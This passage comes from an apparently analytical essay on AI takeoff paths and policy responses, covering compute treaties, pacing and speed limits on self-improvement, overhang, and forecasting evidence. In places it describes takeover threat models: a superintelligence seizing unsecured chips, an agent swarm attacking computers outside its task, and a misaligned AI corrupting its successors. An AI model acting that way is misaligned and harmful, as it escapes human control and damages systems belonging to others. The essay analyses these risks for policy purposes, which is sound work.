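| 2 × 10²⁵ | GPT-4 | Banned | 99 years |
| 10²⁷ | Greenblatt's inefficient first version | Banned | 5,000 years |

The treaty would therefore be strong against LLMs and the kind of brain-like method Greenblatt expects, but very weak against the kind Byrnes expects. If training took 10²⁴ operations, the treaty would delay a small team by years, unless the team secretly linked ten such clusters, which would let it finish in six months.

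In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes concludes that it would be only marginally helpful for governments to know where all the giant data centres are and what code they run. Tens of thousands of groups would be able to train a superintelligence, so there would be too many places to watch.

Plan A has the same weakness. Suppose China has the equivalent of a million H100s and hides 1.5 percent of them. Those 15,000 chips would need more than five years for a run of 10²⁷ operations, but only two days for one of 10²⁴. In the discussion of Plan A, one defender estimated a chance of around 10 percent that a covert project would produce AI able to do nearly all white-collar work before 2040 without being detected. That estimate assumes the project has about a thirtieth of the compute that leading companies had before the deal. This would severely handicap a project building LLMs, but it would be more than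 enough for a method that needs little compute.

A commenter asked how the estimate treats a secret project that rushes to build a brain-like AI. The reply was that sudden improvements that work with far less compute than leading models use are rare, and that people have long thought about brain-like designs without success. This makes a breakthrough in any given year seem unlikely, but it is less reassuring for a deal that has to last about 11 years, from 2029 to 2040, especially if legal AI systems as good as top human scientists speed up neuroscience.

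Chip controls might still limit the damage. Byrnes expects the first superintelligence to gain power partly by taking over unsecured chips. If nearly all large clusters were guarded, fewer chips would be easy to take, though the superintelligence might be able to defeat the guards.

### Slowing AI that does AI research

Automated research is easier to supervise than a basement project because it happens at a few companies with huge data centres, and the AIs doing it leave records of their work. Ord gives several reasons to restrict it. AI might improve faster than safety research or society's ability to respond, and larger jumps between models would give people less chance to learn from weaker models' problems. A single misaligned AI could also corrupt all its successors, and a company a few months ahead could gain an overwhelming lead.

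Ord lists monitoring, human control, limits on how much ability can increase per month, pauses at set levels of ability, and bans on certain methods. Monthly limits and pauses require a reliable scale of ability, which is a serious problem because METR's estimate of how much Anthropic had sped up depended heavily on the scale it assumed.

Support for slowing down grew quickly in 2026, before METR reported that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that the letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

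On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman also supports a voluntary slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI had begun to speed up its own development. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of agents attacked computers unrelated to their task. He worries that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

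Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. He thinks even an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk. In 2023 he saw little point in a pause, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

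On 30 November, Amodei (2026) made the plan more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He suggests a law with five elements: risk assessments, mandatory testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier more generally. He still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

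The same day, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

- people can tell when an AI is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
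- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors

Burnham wants the G20 to adopt them as a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. None of the four sets a speed limit or a threshold, so their effect on a takeoff would depend on standards that Britain's AI Security Institute has yet to publish. American support is also doubtful. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports that President Trump told the United Nations in September that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence", hours before Burnham called for global standards at the same meeting.

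### How much time would a speed limit gain?

Under Amodei's speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days after training a significantly better model before using it to improve future ones, and a government agency could extend the wait. This rule would be easier to enforce than a limit on monthly gains, because inspectors would mostly need to check dates and records of which models were used for which work. They would still have to decide which models count as significantly better.

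The rule directly affects the generation time in Ord's analysis, which is the length of one cycle of self-improvement. A 90-day wait allows only about four cycles a year. If each cycle doubled AI's research ability, that ability could grow 16-fold in a year. A 14-day wait would allow 26 cycles and 67 million-fold growth, though the time needed to train each model would probably keep growth far below that.

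But the expected delay is fairly small. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) modelled a waiting period that starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement to a model, which he considers a generous assumption. The table gives his median estimates, which are very uncertain.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
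|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |

The delay is short because older models can keep doing research during the wait. The company's tools are always two or three months out of date, which slows its research more once each new model is far better than the last.

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version as an experiment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares this to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Over six generations of models, the waits would add up to 84 days. Anthropic also delayed its next pretraining run by six weeks, but Lifland estimates that this puts off dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues.

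Lifland would prefer to cap the compute that companies use for AI research. In the standard growth model, cutting that compute to a fraction c multiplies the speed of progress by c^λ, where λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. At λ = 0.8, a cut to a quarter makes every doubling take three times as long, so a thousandfold gain that would have taken four years would take about twelve. The cap doesn't change whether each doubling comes faster than the last, so it slows the explosion but doesn't prevent it. If the cap were set as a share of a company's compute, research compute could also grow whenever the company bought more chips.

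California may test both ideas. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a bill introduced on 8 December that would cap the share of compute used for frontier AI research and impose a waiting period from April 2027. The bill would cover developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on such research and have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations. This training threshold is 500 times Byrnes's estimate for a brain-like AGI, so the bill would exempt a group like the fifteen people in a basement in his scenario.

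Even a rule that covered them would have little effect, because the takeoff Byrnes describes doesn't need AI to do the research. In that scenario, limits on automated research would matter mainly before the breakthrough, by delaying LLMs that might find the method themselves.

People disagree about how much delay is enough. Lifland thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small, far more than the American lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international deal. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks a pause would probably be a blunder because progress might later resume from a worse position, but complains that nobody has worked out what the alternative, pacing, would mean in practice.

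Lifland and colleagues argue that a slowdown in the United States alone would also slow Chinese companies, because they learn from the outputs of American models and could steal American algorithms. A US slowdown therefore wouldn't necessarily give China the lead. How much this helps depends on how far Chinese progress relies on American work.

### Restricting the search for new methods

If a brain-like method needs few chips, the remaining option is to stop people from finding or publishing it. Scher and colleagues would restrict research that advances towards superintelligence, using interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance. Byrnes thinks the decisive work is researchers trying out toy models and posting their papers and code online. He thinks this work is so unlikely to be regulated that discussing it is "a waste of time".

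He has a good point that a ban would be hard to enforce. The work needs no special equipment, and a theory of how the cortex learns could interest a doctor as much as an AI developer. A ban broad enough to cover the dangerous paper would also cover a lot of ordinary neuroscience, and officials could write a narrower one only if they recognised the right idea before most experts did.

Byrnes also warns that campaigns against LLMs can help the researchers who worry him most, those trying to replace LLMs. These researchers can tell campaigners that they are on the same side. He says almost everyone he can think of who does this work already describes it in safety-sounding terms such as "controllability", "robustness" or "interpretability". He thinks most of them are sincere but mistaken, and expects them to persuade regulators too. Campaigns that explain the risk without focusing on LLMs would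 avoid this problem, though he expects them to delay AGI only slightly.

Plan A would also require companies to publish the architectures and training methods they use in frontier data centres. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* says this would speed up safety research, expose dangerous practices and make agreements easier to enforce. This is plausible for LLMs, because a published method is little use without a huge cluster. But if a method for brain-like AI ran on a few chips, publishing it would give thousands of groups the only thing they lacked to build one.

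AI companies faced a smaller version of this problem in December 2026, after their models found weaknesses in cryptography. OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government about the findings and did not publish them. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

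The episode shows that two competitors can agree to keep dangerous results private, at least for a few days. It also suggests that holding back a known result is easier than giving up the search for more. But conditions were unusually favourable, since only a few companies had models that strong and nearly everyone benefits from working encryption. Governments could also fix the problem by switching to newer cryptography. Scientists who find part of a brain-like method, by contrast, may not know it is dangerous, and their careers depend on publishing.

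News of the weaknesses came out even though the details didn't, so other researchers know there is something to find. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. If discoveries in cryptography are hard to contain, a method that a small team can test cheaply is probably even harder to contain.

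### Spending a lead

A developer that is far ahead could use its lead to test each version carefully before building a stronger one. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes says this is the only way he can see to deliberately slow a brain-like takeoff. The developer, whether one group or a consortium, would also have to keep its algorithms extremely secret. Byrnes thinks this could realistically gain months, not years.

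We can see why from his own estimate that 30 person-years of research remain. Suppose one project has finished all of it and its closest rival still has 20 person-years to do. A rival with 15 people needs 16 months, and one with 60 people needs four. If someone leaks the design, the rival only has to copy and train it, which might take less than two weeks. The leader also can't be sure how much time it has, because a rival has the same reasons to keep quiet.

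Secrecy would also make the time less useful. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) says that developing AI safely depends on safety research, risk assessment, and "capability restraint", the ability to hold AI back when safety requires it. Byrnes thinks a brain-like method would bring capability restraint into conflict with the other two. If the details got out, others would rush ahead, leaving no time for either. If they stayed secret, outside experts couldn't study the risks or help to solve them.

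A brain-like AI would also be harder to test than an LLM. It would keep learning, so it might fail a test of a dangerous ability and then acquire that ability a week later. Byrnes therefore wants researchers to prepare safety methods and secure test procedures while the brain-like method still looks irrelevant. Amodei thinks researchers can already learn a lot about safety from current models, but those lessons may not apply to an AI that learns differently.

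Companies working on LLMs are even less able to wait on their own. Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models were about equally capable in November 2026, so either company could fall behind if it stopped for a few months. Amodei therefore wants companies to slow down together, though he notes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support.

### Would a pause make the takeoff more sudden?

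The overhang argument is that slowing AI down can make a later takeoff more abrupt. If governments ban large training runs but factories keep making chips, developers will have far more computing power when the ban ends. They could then skip the intermediate models that would have warned the world. According to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Tom Davidson calls this the "dry tinder" problem.

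Suppose the largest training run uses 10²⁷ operations when a four-year ban begins, AI starts to transform the economy at 10²⁸, and superintelligence needs 10²⁹. The last two figures are invented for the example. Suppose also that algorithms don't improve and that, without a ban, compute for the largest run grows 4.1-fold a year, as it has for notable models. When the ban ends, developers immediately use all the chips they have, and growth returns to its old rate.

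| What happens | AI transforms the economy | Superintelligence | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | After 1.6 years | After 3.3 years | 20 months |
| Ban, available compute grows 4.1-fold a year | 4 years | 4 years | None |
| Ban, available compute grows 1.5-fold a year | 4.5 years | 6.1 years | 20 months |
| Ban, available compute stays the same | 5.6 years | 7.3 years | 20 months |

In the second row, the ban gains only eight months and removes all of the warning. In the third and fourth rows, it gains about three or four years and removes none of the warning. The overhang argument is strong against a ban on training alone, but weak against one that also slows the supply of chips.

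A ban would probably slow that supply somewhat, because companies buy many chips to train bigger models. They would still need chips to serve customers, which both the treaty and Plan A allow. Algorithmic progress could build up in the same way. If algorithms became twice as efficient every year during the ban, the third row would gain another factor of 16. AI would then transform the economy as soon as the ban ended, and superintelligence would follow about five weeks later if the same algorithmic progress continued. This is a strong reason for a treaty to restrict research as well as chips.

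Plan A is meant to make the build-up reversible. If the deal broke down, chips made since it began would be destroyed, for example with kill switches controlled by the rival country. Supporters call this "mutually assured compute destruction". It would work only if each side had found nearly all the other's chips and believed the other would use the switches. The plan needs a safeguard like this because its supporters think there is about an even chance that the deal would dissolve or seriously weaken before a covert project could succeed.

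For a brain-like method, the overhang already exists. The biggest clusters already have far more computing power than Byrnes thinks the method needs, and he expects the world to have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of human-level AGIs by the time someone finds it. A pause in LLM training would add to the stock of chips only if chip production continued. Destroying the chips made during the pause would leave the older ones.

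## What evidence would tell these paths apart?

The paths differ in what an observer would see beforehand, but some differences appear much later than others. In the table, "warning" is the time between the first clear sign that a path is under way and the arrival of superintelligence. The entries are rough, and several paths could happen together.

| Path | Compute needed | Leading groups | Warning | First visible sign | Economy beforehand |
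|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden brain-like takeoff | One gaming card to about ten data-centre chips | One small team | Two years at most, perhaps none | An obscure method does something LLMs can't | Much like today's, with better LLMs |
| Brain-like method in steps | A huge cluster at first, far less later | A few companies | Several years | An expensive new learner beats experts at some tasks | The new method spreads and earns money |
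| LLMs get there first | The largest clusters | A few companies, others months behind | Years | Models finish ever longer projects without help | AI does much of office work |
| Automated AI research | The largest clusters | One to a few companies | Months to several years | Research speeds up more than extra chips and staff explain | Software work changes most |
| Change over decades | More than companies can soon afford, or unknown | Many | Decades | Progress or adoption stalls for years | Slow, steady change |
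| Many cooperating systems | Modest for each, large in total | Many firms | Years, with no clear start | A network does jobs that none of its members can | Wide use of specialised services |
| Copied brains | Thousands of today's chips per copy | Up to dozens of projects | Decades of brain mapping | An emulated animal learns and remembers | Little change until copies cost less than workers |
| People slow it down | Whatever the rules allow | A few supervised developers | Extra months or years | Governments enforce limits on chips or research | Depends on the limits |

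The amount of compute needed to train a general AI would separate the paths most clearly. Byrnes expects it to be small, so he would be right if somebody trained one on ten chips and wrong if it took a cluster that only three companies own. But nobody can measure how much compute a method needs before the method exists, and today's clusters show only what LLMs need. The number of leading groups can't yet separate the paths either. A few companies lead in LLMs now, but that would also be true in the years before an unknown team overtook them.

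Economic evidence distinguishes these paths better late in the process than early on. If LLMs did most office work, superintelligence could no longer arrive in a world much like today's. So far, hiring of young people has weakened but there have been no widespread job losses, which fits nearly every row of the table.

The "first visible sign" column is the most useful because these signs come early enough to act on. For example, the LLM path and the automated research path look alike until AI starts to speed up research by itself. METR's and OpenAI's data suggest this may have begun.

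The fastest and slowest paths are the hardest to tell apart. Suppose LLMs stop short of general intelligence in 2029 and nothing better appears for ten years. Those ten years would be consistent with change taking decades, but Byrnes would have predicted them too.

### How little a quiet year shows

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects the new method to stay obscure until shortly before superintelligence, so seeing only smooth progress in LLMs fits his prediction.

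Finding forerunners afterwards wouldn't show which path AI had taken either. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky says that after any fast takeoff, people will be able to point to earlier systems that foreshadowed it. He notes that an hour before the first nuclear reactor became critical, there was a pile that was almost critical. That progress was continuous, but it would have given an outsider no useful warning.

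Bayes' theorem shows how far such evidence should move someone. If B is the claim that a sudden brain-like takeoff will happen, and E is the evidence, then:

new odds of B = old odds of B × P(E | B) ÷ P(E | not B)

The fraction compares how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis. Suppose a reader initially gives B a 20 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 4. The likelihoods below are invented for the example.

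| Evidence | Chance if B is true | Chance if B is false | New probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more year of smooth LLM progress, with no brain-like method in sight | 85% | 95% | 18% |
| Five such years | 44% | 77% | 13% |
| By 2030, LLMs run long, open-ended projects unaided | 5% | 40% | 3% |
| By 2030, they still can't | 95% | 60% | 28% |

One quiet year lowers the probability from 20 percent to 18. The second row treats the five years as independent. This probably exaggerates the effect, because after two or three smooth years both sides expect another one.

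The result depends on what a reader thinks the theory predicts. If a reader thought a year of smooth LLM progress had only a 50 percent chance under Byrnes's view, seeing one would lower the probability of that view to 12 percent. His old claim that LLMs would plateau would have lost much more credibility in 2026 than his current claim, which rules out less.

Someone who would lower the probability of B to 3 percent after an LLM success must also raise it if the success doesn't come. In this example, they should raise it to 28 percent if LLMs still haven't succeeded by 2030.

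The absence of a brain-like method will eventually be stronger evidence against a sudden brain-like takeoff. Byrnes's range for superintelligence runs from about 2030 to 2050. If every year in it is equally likely and superintelligence hasn't arrived by 2040, half of the probability will be gone. A 20 percent estimate for this path would then fall to 11 percent if the other paths were unaffected. But they would be affected, because people who expect LLMs to produce superintelligence within a few years would be even more surprised not to have it by 2040.

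Past failures to find the method are weaker evidence than they seem that it is out of reach. A comment on *Foom & Doom 1* estimates that a human lifetime of brain activity is roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, and that this much training cost about $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 in 2030. Until recently, few researchers could have afforded many experiments on that scale. If the method is within reach, the next ten years will be a much better test than the last ten. The commenter still wouldn't put the chance of AGI within ten years above about 25 percent on these grounds alone.

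### What would count against a sudden brain-like takeoff?

The clearest evidence would be an LLM that runs a long, open-ended project without help. Running a billion-dollar company, Byrnes's example, would be the full test, but smaller tests would come sooner. For example, a model might spend six months building up a new field of research, with each month's work depending on ideas from the month before. If it succeeded, that would refute Byrnes's opening claim.

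Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should also rethink if AI completes software projects lasting several weeks by itself, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. Either event would count heavily against the view that change will take decades. It would count less against Byrnes's view, because software and much of AI research give quick feedback, which suits LLMs. He also writes that he isn't sure he would care even if LLMs discovered the new method by themselves, because he is concerned with what happens afterwards.

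A new method that became useful and then improved slowly for years would contradict his estimate of 0 to 30 person-years. A company with 100 researchers does 30 person-years of work in less than four months, so the test could be quick. But people would have to agree in advance on when to start counting, because otherwise a defender of the short gap could always say that the method hadn't become relevant yet. A reasonable starting point would be the date when customers first pay for intellectual work that LLMs can't do.

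Byrnes considers a case in which AIs of ordinary human ability spread around the world for five years. He argues that a superintelligence would still arrive later and could outbid or crush them all. Five slow years would therefore refute his prediction about timing but do little to weaken his fear of a decisive advantage.

Neuroscience could also test the scenario. Byrnes points out that researchers could turn a correct and complete theory of the cortex into a simulation that sees, talks and invents. If the simulation needed a giant computing cluster to learn, that would be strong evidence against the version of the scenario in which brain-like AI needs little compute, though later simulations might need less.

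### Where would a new method show first?

Three abilities would be early signs, provided that a system learned them without first absorbing the internet.

**Learning from child-sized data.** The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest, limits training data to 100 million words, roughly what a child hears by early adolescence. A system that trained on this little text and could reason through unfamiliar problems as well as a frontier model would be stronger evidence than one that predicted the next word with low error, since even small language models seem to beat people at next-word prediction.

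**Learning new games from scratch.** LLMs trained on an enormous amount of text have the best scores on ARC-AGI-3. It would be much more surprising if a small network reached those scores without training on any text, or if a program explored Private Eye, the Atari game that EfficientZero V2 failed at, as well as a person does.

**Continual learning.** Researchers could give two copies of a system the same unfamiliar job for six months and let only one of them change its weights. If that copy kept pulling ahead, it would be learning something that doesn't fit in a context window.

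How developers prepare an AI for a new job is another clue. In a reply under his essay, Byrnes imagines an AI that has to run a restaurant. He expects LLM developers to collect emails and files from successful owners, or to build a simulated restaurant for practice. Human owners don't need either, and an AI that could also learn the trade on the job would be a different kind of learner from an LLM.

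Robotics is a good place to look for evidence because a person can learn to operate a new remote-controlled robot within hours, and Byrnes thinks a brain-like AI could too. He says an early version might already be earning money in robotics while the rest of the world ignores it.

By his account, people would have little time to react once a system passed all of these tests at human level. Partial progress would give more warning. For example, if a method went from needing 1,000 times as much experience as a person to needing 100 times as much within a year, it would deserve attention even if LLMs still beat it at everything.

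### Who is looking for one?

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and the best-known sceptic of LLMs, left Meta in late 2025 after about 12 years as its chief AI scientist and founded AMI Labs, now a large company. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he considers LLMs a dead end. AMI builds "world models", which learn to predict how a situation will develop. Its approach, called JEPA, predicts an abstract description of what comes next instead of every pixel or word, so the network doesn't have to model unpredictable details.

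AMI raised $1.03 billion in its first funding round. According to DoNews' *杨立昆*, a Chinese news page about LeCun, the round valued the company at $3.5 billion and included Nvidia and Samsung. At the rental prices used earlier, $1.03 billion would pay for more than 36,000 training runs of the size Byrnes expects, or about 700 at Carlsmith's central estimate for a human life. If training costs that little, AMI already has enough money and only needs to find the method.

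Its results so far are mixed. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that papers from LeCun's circle in late May gave mathematical support for JEPA's training target but found that current models are brittle. In September, an AMI vice-president said the company was still in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss products, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

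David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, founded Ineffable Intelligence in London. The company aims to build an AI that discovers knowledge through reinforcement learning from its own experience, with little reliance on human examples. Its first funding round also raised about $1 billion. Of these companies, Silver's is the closest to Byrnes's description, since Byrnes uses AlphaZero as his main analogy for how a brain-like AI would learn.

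World Labs, which Fei-Fei Li helped found in 2024, makes models that generate explorable three-dimensional worlds. In September, World Labs (2026) agreed to join the chipmaker AMD, saying that its next steps required more scale and closer work with hardware. This is slight evidence that small teams with little hardware won't be able to build this kind of world model, at least. Smaller founders are also turning to physical AI. AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes Louis Castricato, a computer scientist who began to feel he was at a dead end in his eighth year of studying LLMs.

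Investors and journalists are watching these companies, which makes it somewhat less likely that the inventor will be completely unknown, but doesn't guarantee a warning. ClawBeat reports that the companies are secretive to avoid attracting rivals, and that even a firm supplying them with data knows little about how they will use it.

LeCun doesn't expect the local takeoff that Byrnes expects. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used LLMs to extract the arguments that guests made about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast. One of LeCun's premises was that breakthroughs spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting decisive advantage. Someone can therefore reject both LLMs and a local takeoff.

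### How good have the forecasts been?

The best-known bet between the two sides was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8 percent chance that an AI would be able to win gold in one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16 percent.

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google both announced gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that its experimental LLM had two sessions of four and a half hours, with no tools or internet. Christiano later confirmed that Yudkowsky's side had won the bet.

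Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had, so the result favours his forecast by two to one. If every AI had failed, the result would have favoured Christiano's forecast by only 1.1 to one (0.92 ÷ 0.84). Christiano had said beforehand that losing the bet might raise his probability of a "hard" takeoff from 30 percent to 50. That change corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 2.3, which is slightly stronger evidence than the two forecasts alone implied.

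The IMO result is still weak evidence about a brain-like method. Christiano noted that companies had spent little on automated theorem proving, so the bet couldn't test whether progress is smooth in crowded fields. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the gold medals revealed hardly any new ability, because a Google model had already solved a medium-hard problem from an elite American contest that May. The winning systems were LLMs from large companies, and none of them solved the hardest problem of 2025. Yudkowsky was closer to right about the timing, but the result didn't come from a small team with a secret method.

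Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for better bets. Yudkowsky named several events that seemed more likely under Christiano's view than his own, including the world economy doubling within a four-year period before the world ends. They couldn't find a clear disagreement of this kind that would be settled in time to matter.

*AI 2027* is easier to score because it gives dates. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress was about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario, so six months of progress in the scenario took about nine in reality. A later revision raised the estimate to about 75 percent.

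In November 2026, the same group found one measure on which events were five months ahead of the scenario. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from METR's study of Anthropic that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, meaning AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put only a 50 percent chance on this happening before 2029.

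The five-month lead depends on METR's uncertain estimate and might disappear if the true acceleration is near the bottom of METR's range. *AI 2027* has been a good guide to the years before a takeoff, but its account of the takeoff has not been tested.

Other forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, as events they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. This is a reason to distrust forecasts of slow LLM progress, including confident ones from people with good records in other fields, but it doesn't show that progress will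 jump.

*Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* argues that Yudkowsky's model of a sudden takeoff should have a low probability because rival models, such as Hanson's, have predicted AI progress better. This objection works against anyone who expected a small team to build AGI without years of useful AI beforehand. Byrnes can accept nearly all of that history because he thinks it concerns the wrong paradigm. But this also means that his version of the model has been tested less, which is the main reason it has failed fewer tests.

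### What do experts expect?

Most surveys cover when AI will reach some level, and few cover how fast it will progress after that. The largest that did was AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or journals. In one question, AI Impacts described a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research and development, and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster in less than five years. It then asked how likely this argument was to be broadly correct. Slightly more than half of those who answered chose "about even chance" or higher.

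The organisation divided its questions among the participants, so the number who answered this one was well below 2,778. The question concerns all technology, allows up to five years, and assumes that AI already does the research. A researcher could agree with it and still reject both Byrnes's scenario and a takeoff within two years. AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions another round in 2024, but Sarma and colleagues, writing in early 2026, still treated the 2023 round as the latest large survey.

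The Forecasting Research Institute runs a more frequent survey called LEAP, which asks computer scientists, economists and other experts for forecasts. Its best-known result shows how much wording matters. The institute first reported that experts saw a 23 percent chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI would compress years of research into days or weeks and outperform any human software engineer. It changed the wording after criticism. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) records that the average expert had predicted that 23 percent of the panel would choose the rapid scenario in 2030 as the closest match to reality.

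An answer of 23 percent could come from an expert who is certain that progress will be moderate but expects 23 percent of colleagues to describe it as rapid, or from one who sees a 23 percent chance that everybody will agree it was rapid. The scenario also describes how capable AI will be in 2030, and AI could reach that level gradually or suddenly.

*Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports that in a survey between 20 April and 11 May 2026, both the experts and the superforecasters on LEAP's panel expected AI to have a greater impact by 2040 than they had nine months earlier. This finding also concerns the size of the expected change, not its speed.

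Interviews address the mechanism behind a sudden takeoff more directly. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as AI that builds better AI, faster each time, until the process no longer needs people. Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself in this way, though 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth.

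Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require new ideas. Participants attributed this split partly to social factors. Company researchers said they had watched earlier objections fail, but their employers also have investors to impress. Some academics feared that colleagues would think they were cranks for raising the subject. The split is therefore weak evidence for either side. The sample is also small and not random, since only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and the team recruited partly among people who had written about AI self-improvement.

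Field and colleagues also asked what would change their participants' minds. Several named achievements in mathematics competitions, new algorithms, or AI that made researchers ten times as productive. One wanted to see AI complete tasks that take a person 40 hours, and thought this might take five more doublings of the time horizon. At the recent rate of one doubling every three and a half months, five doublings from September 2025 would take until early 2027.
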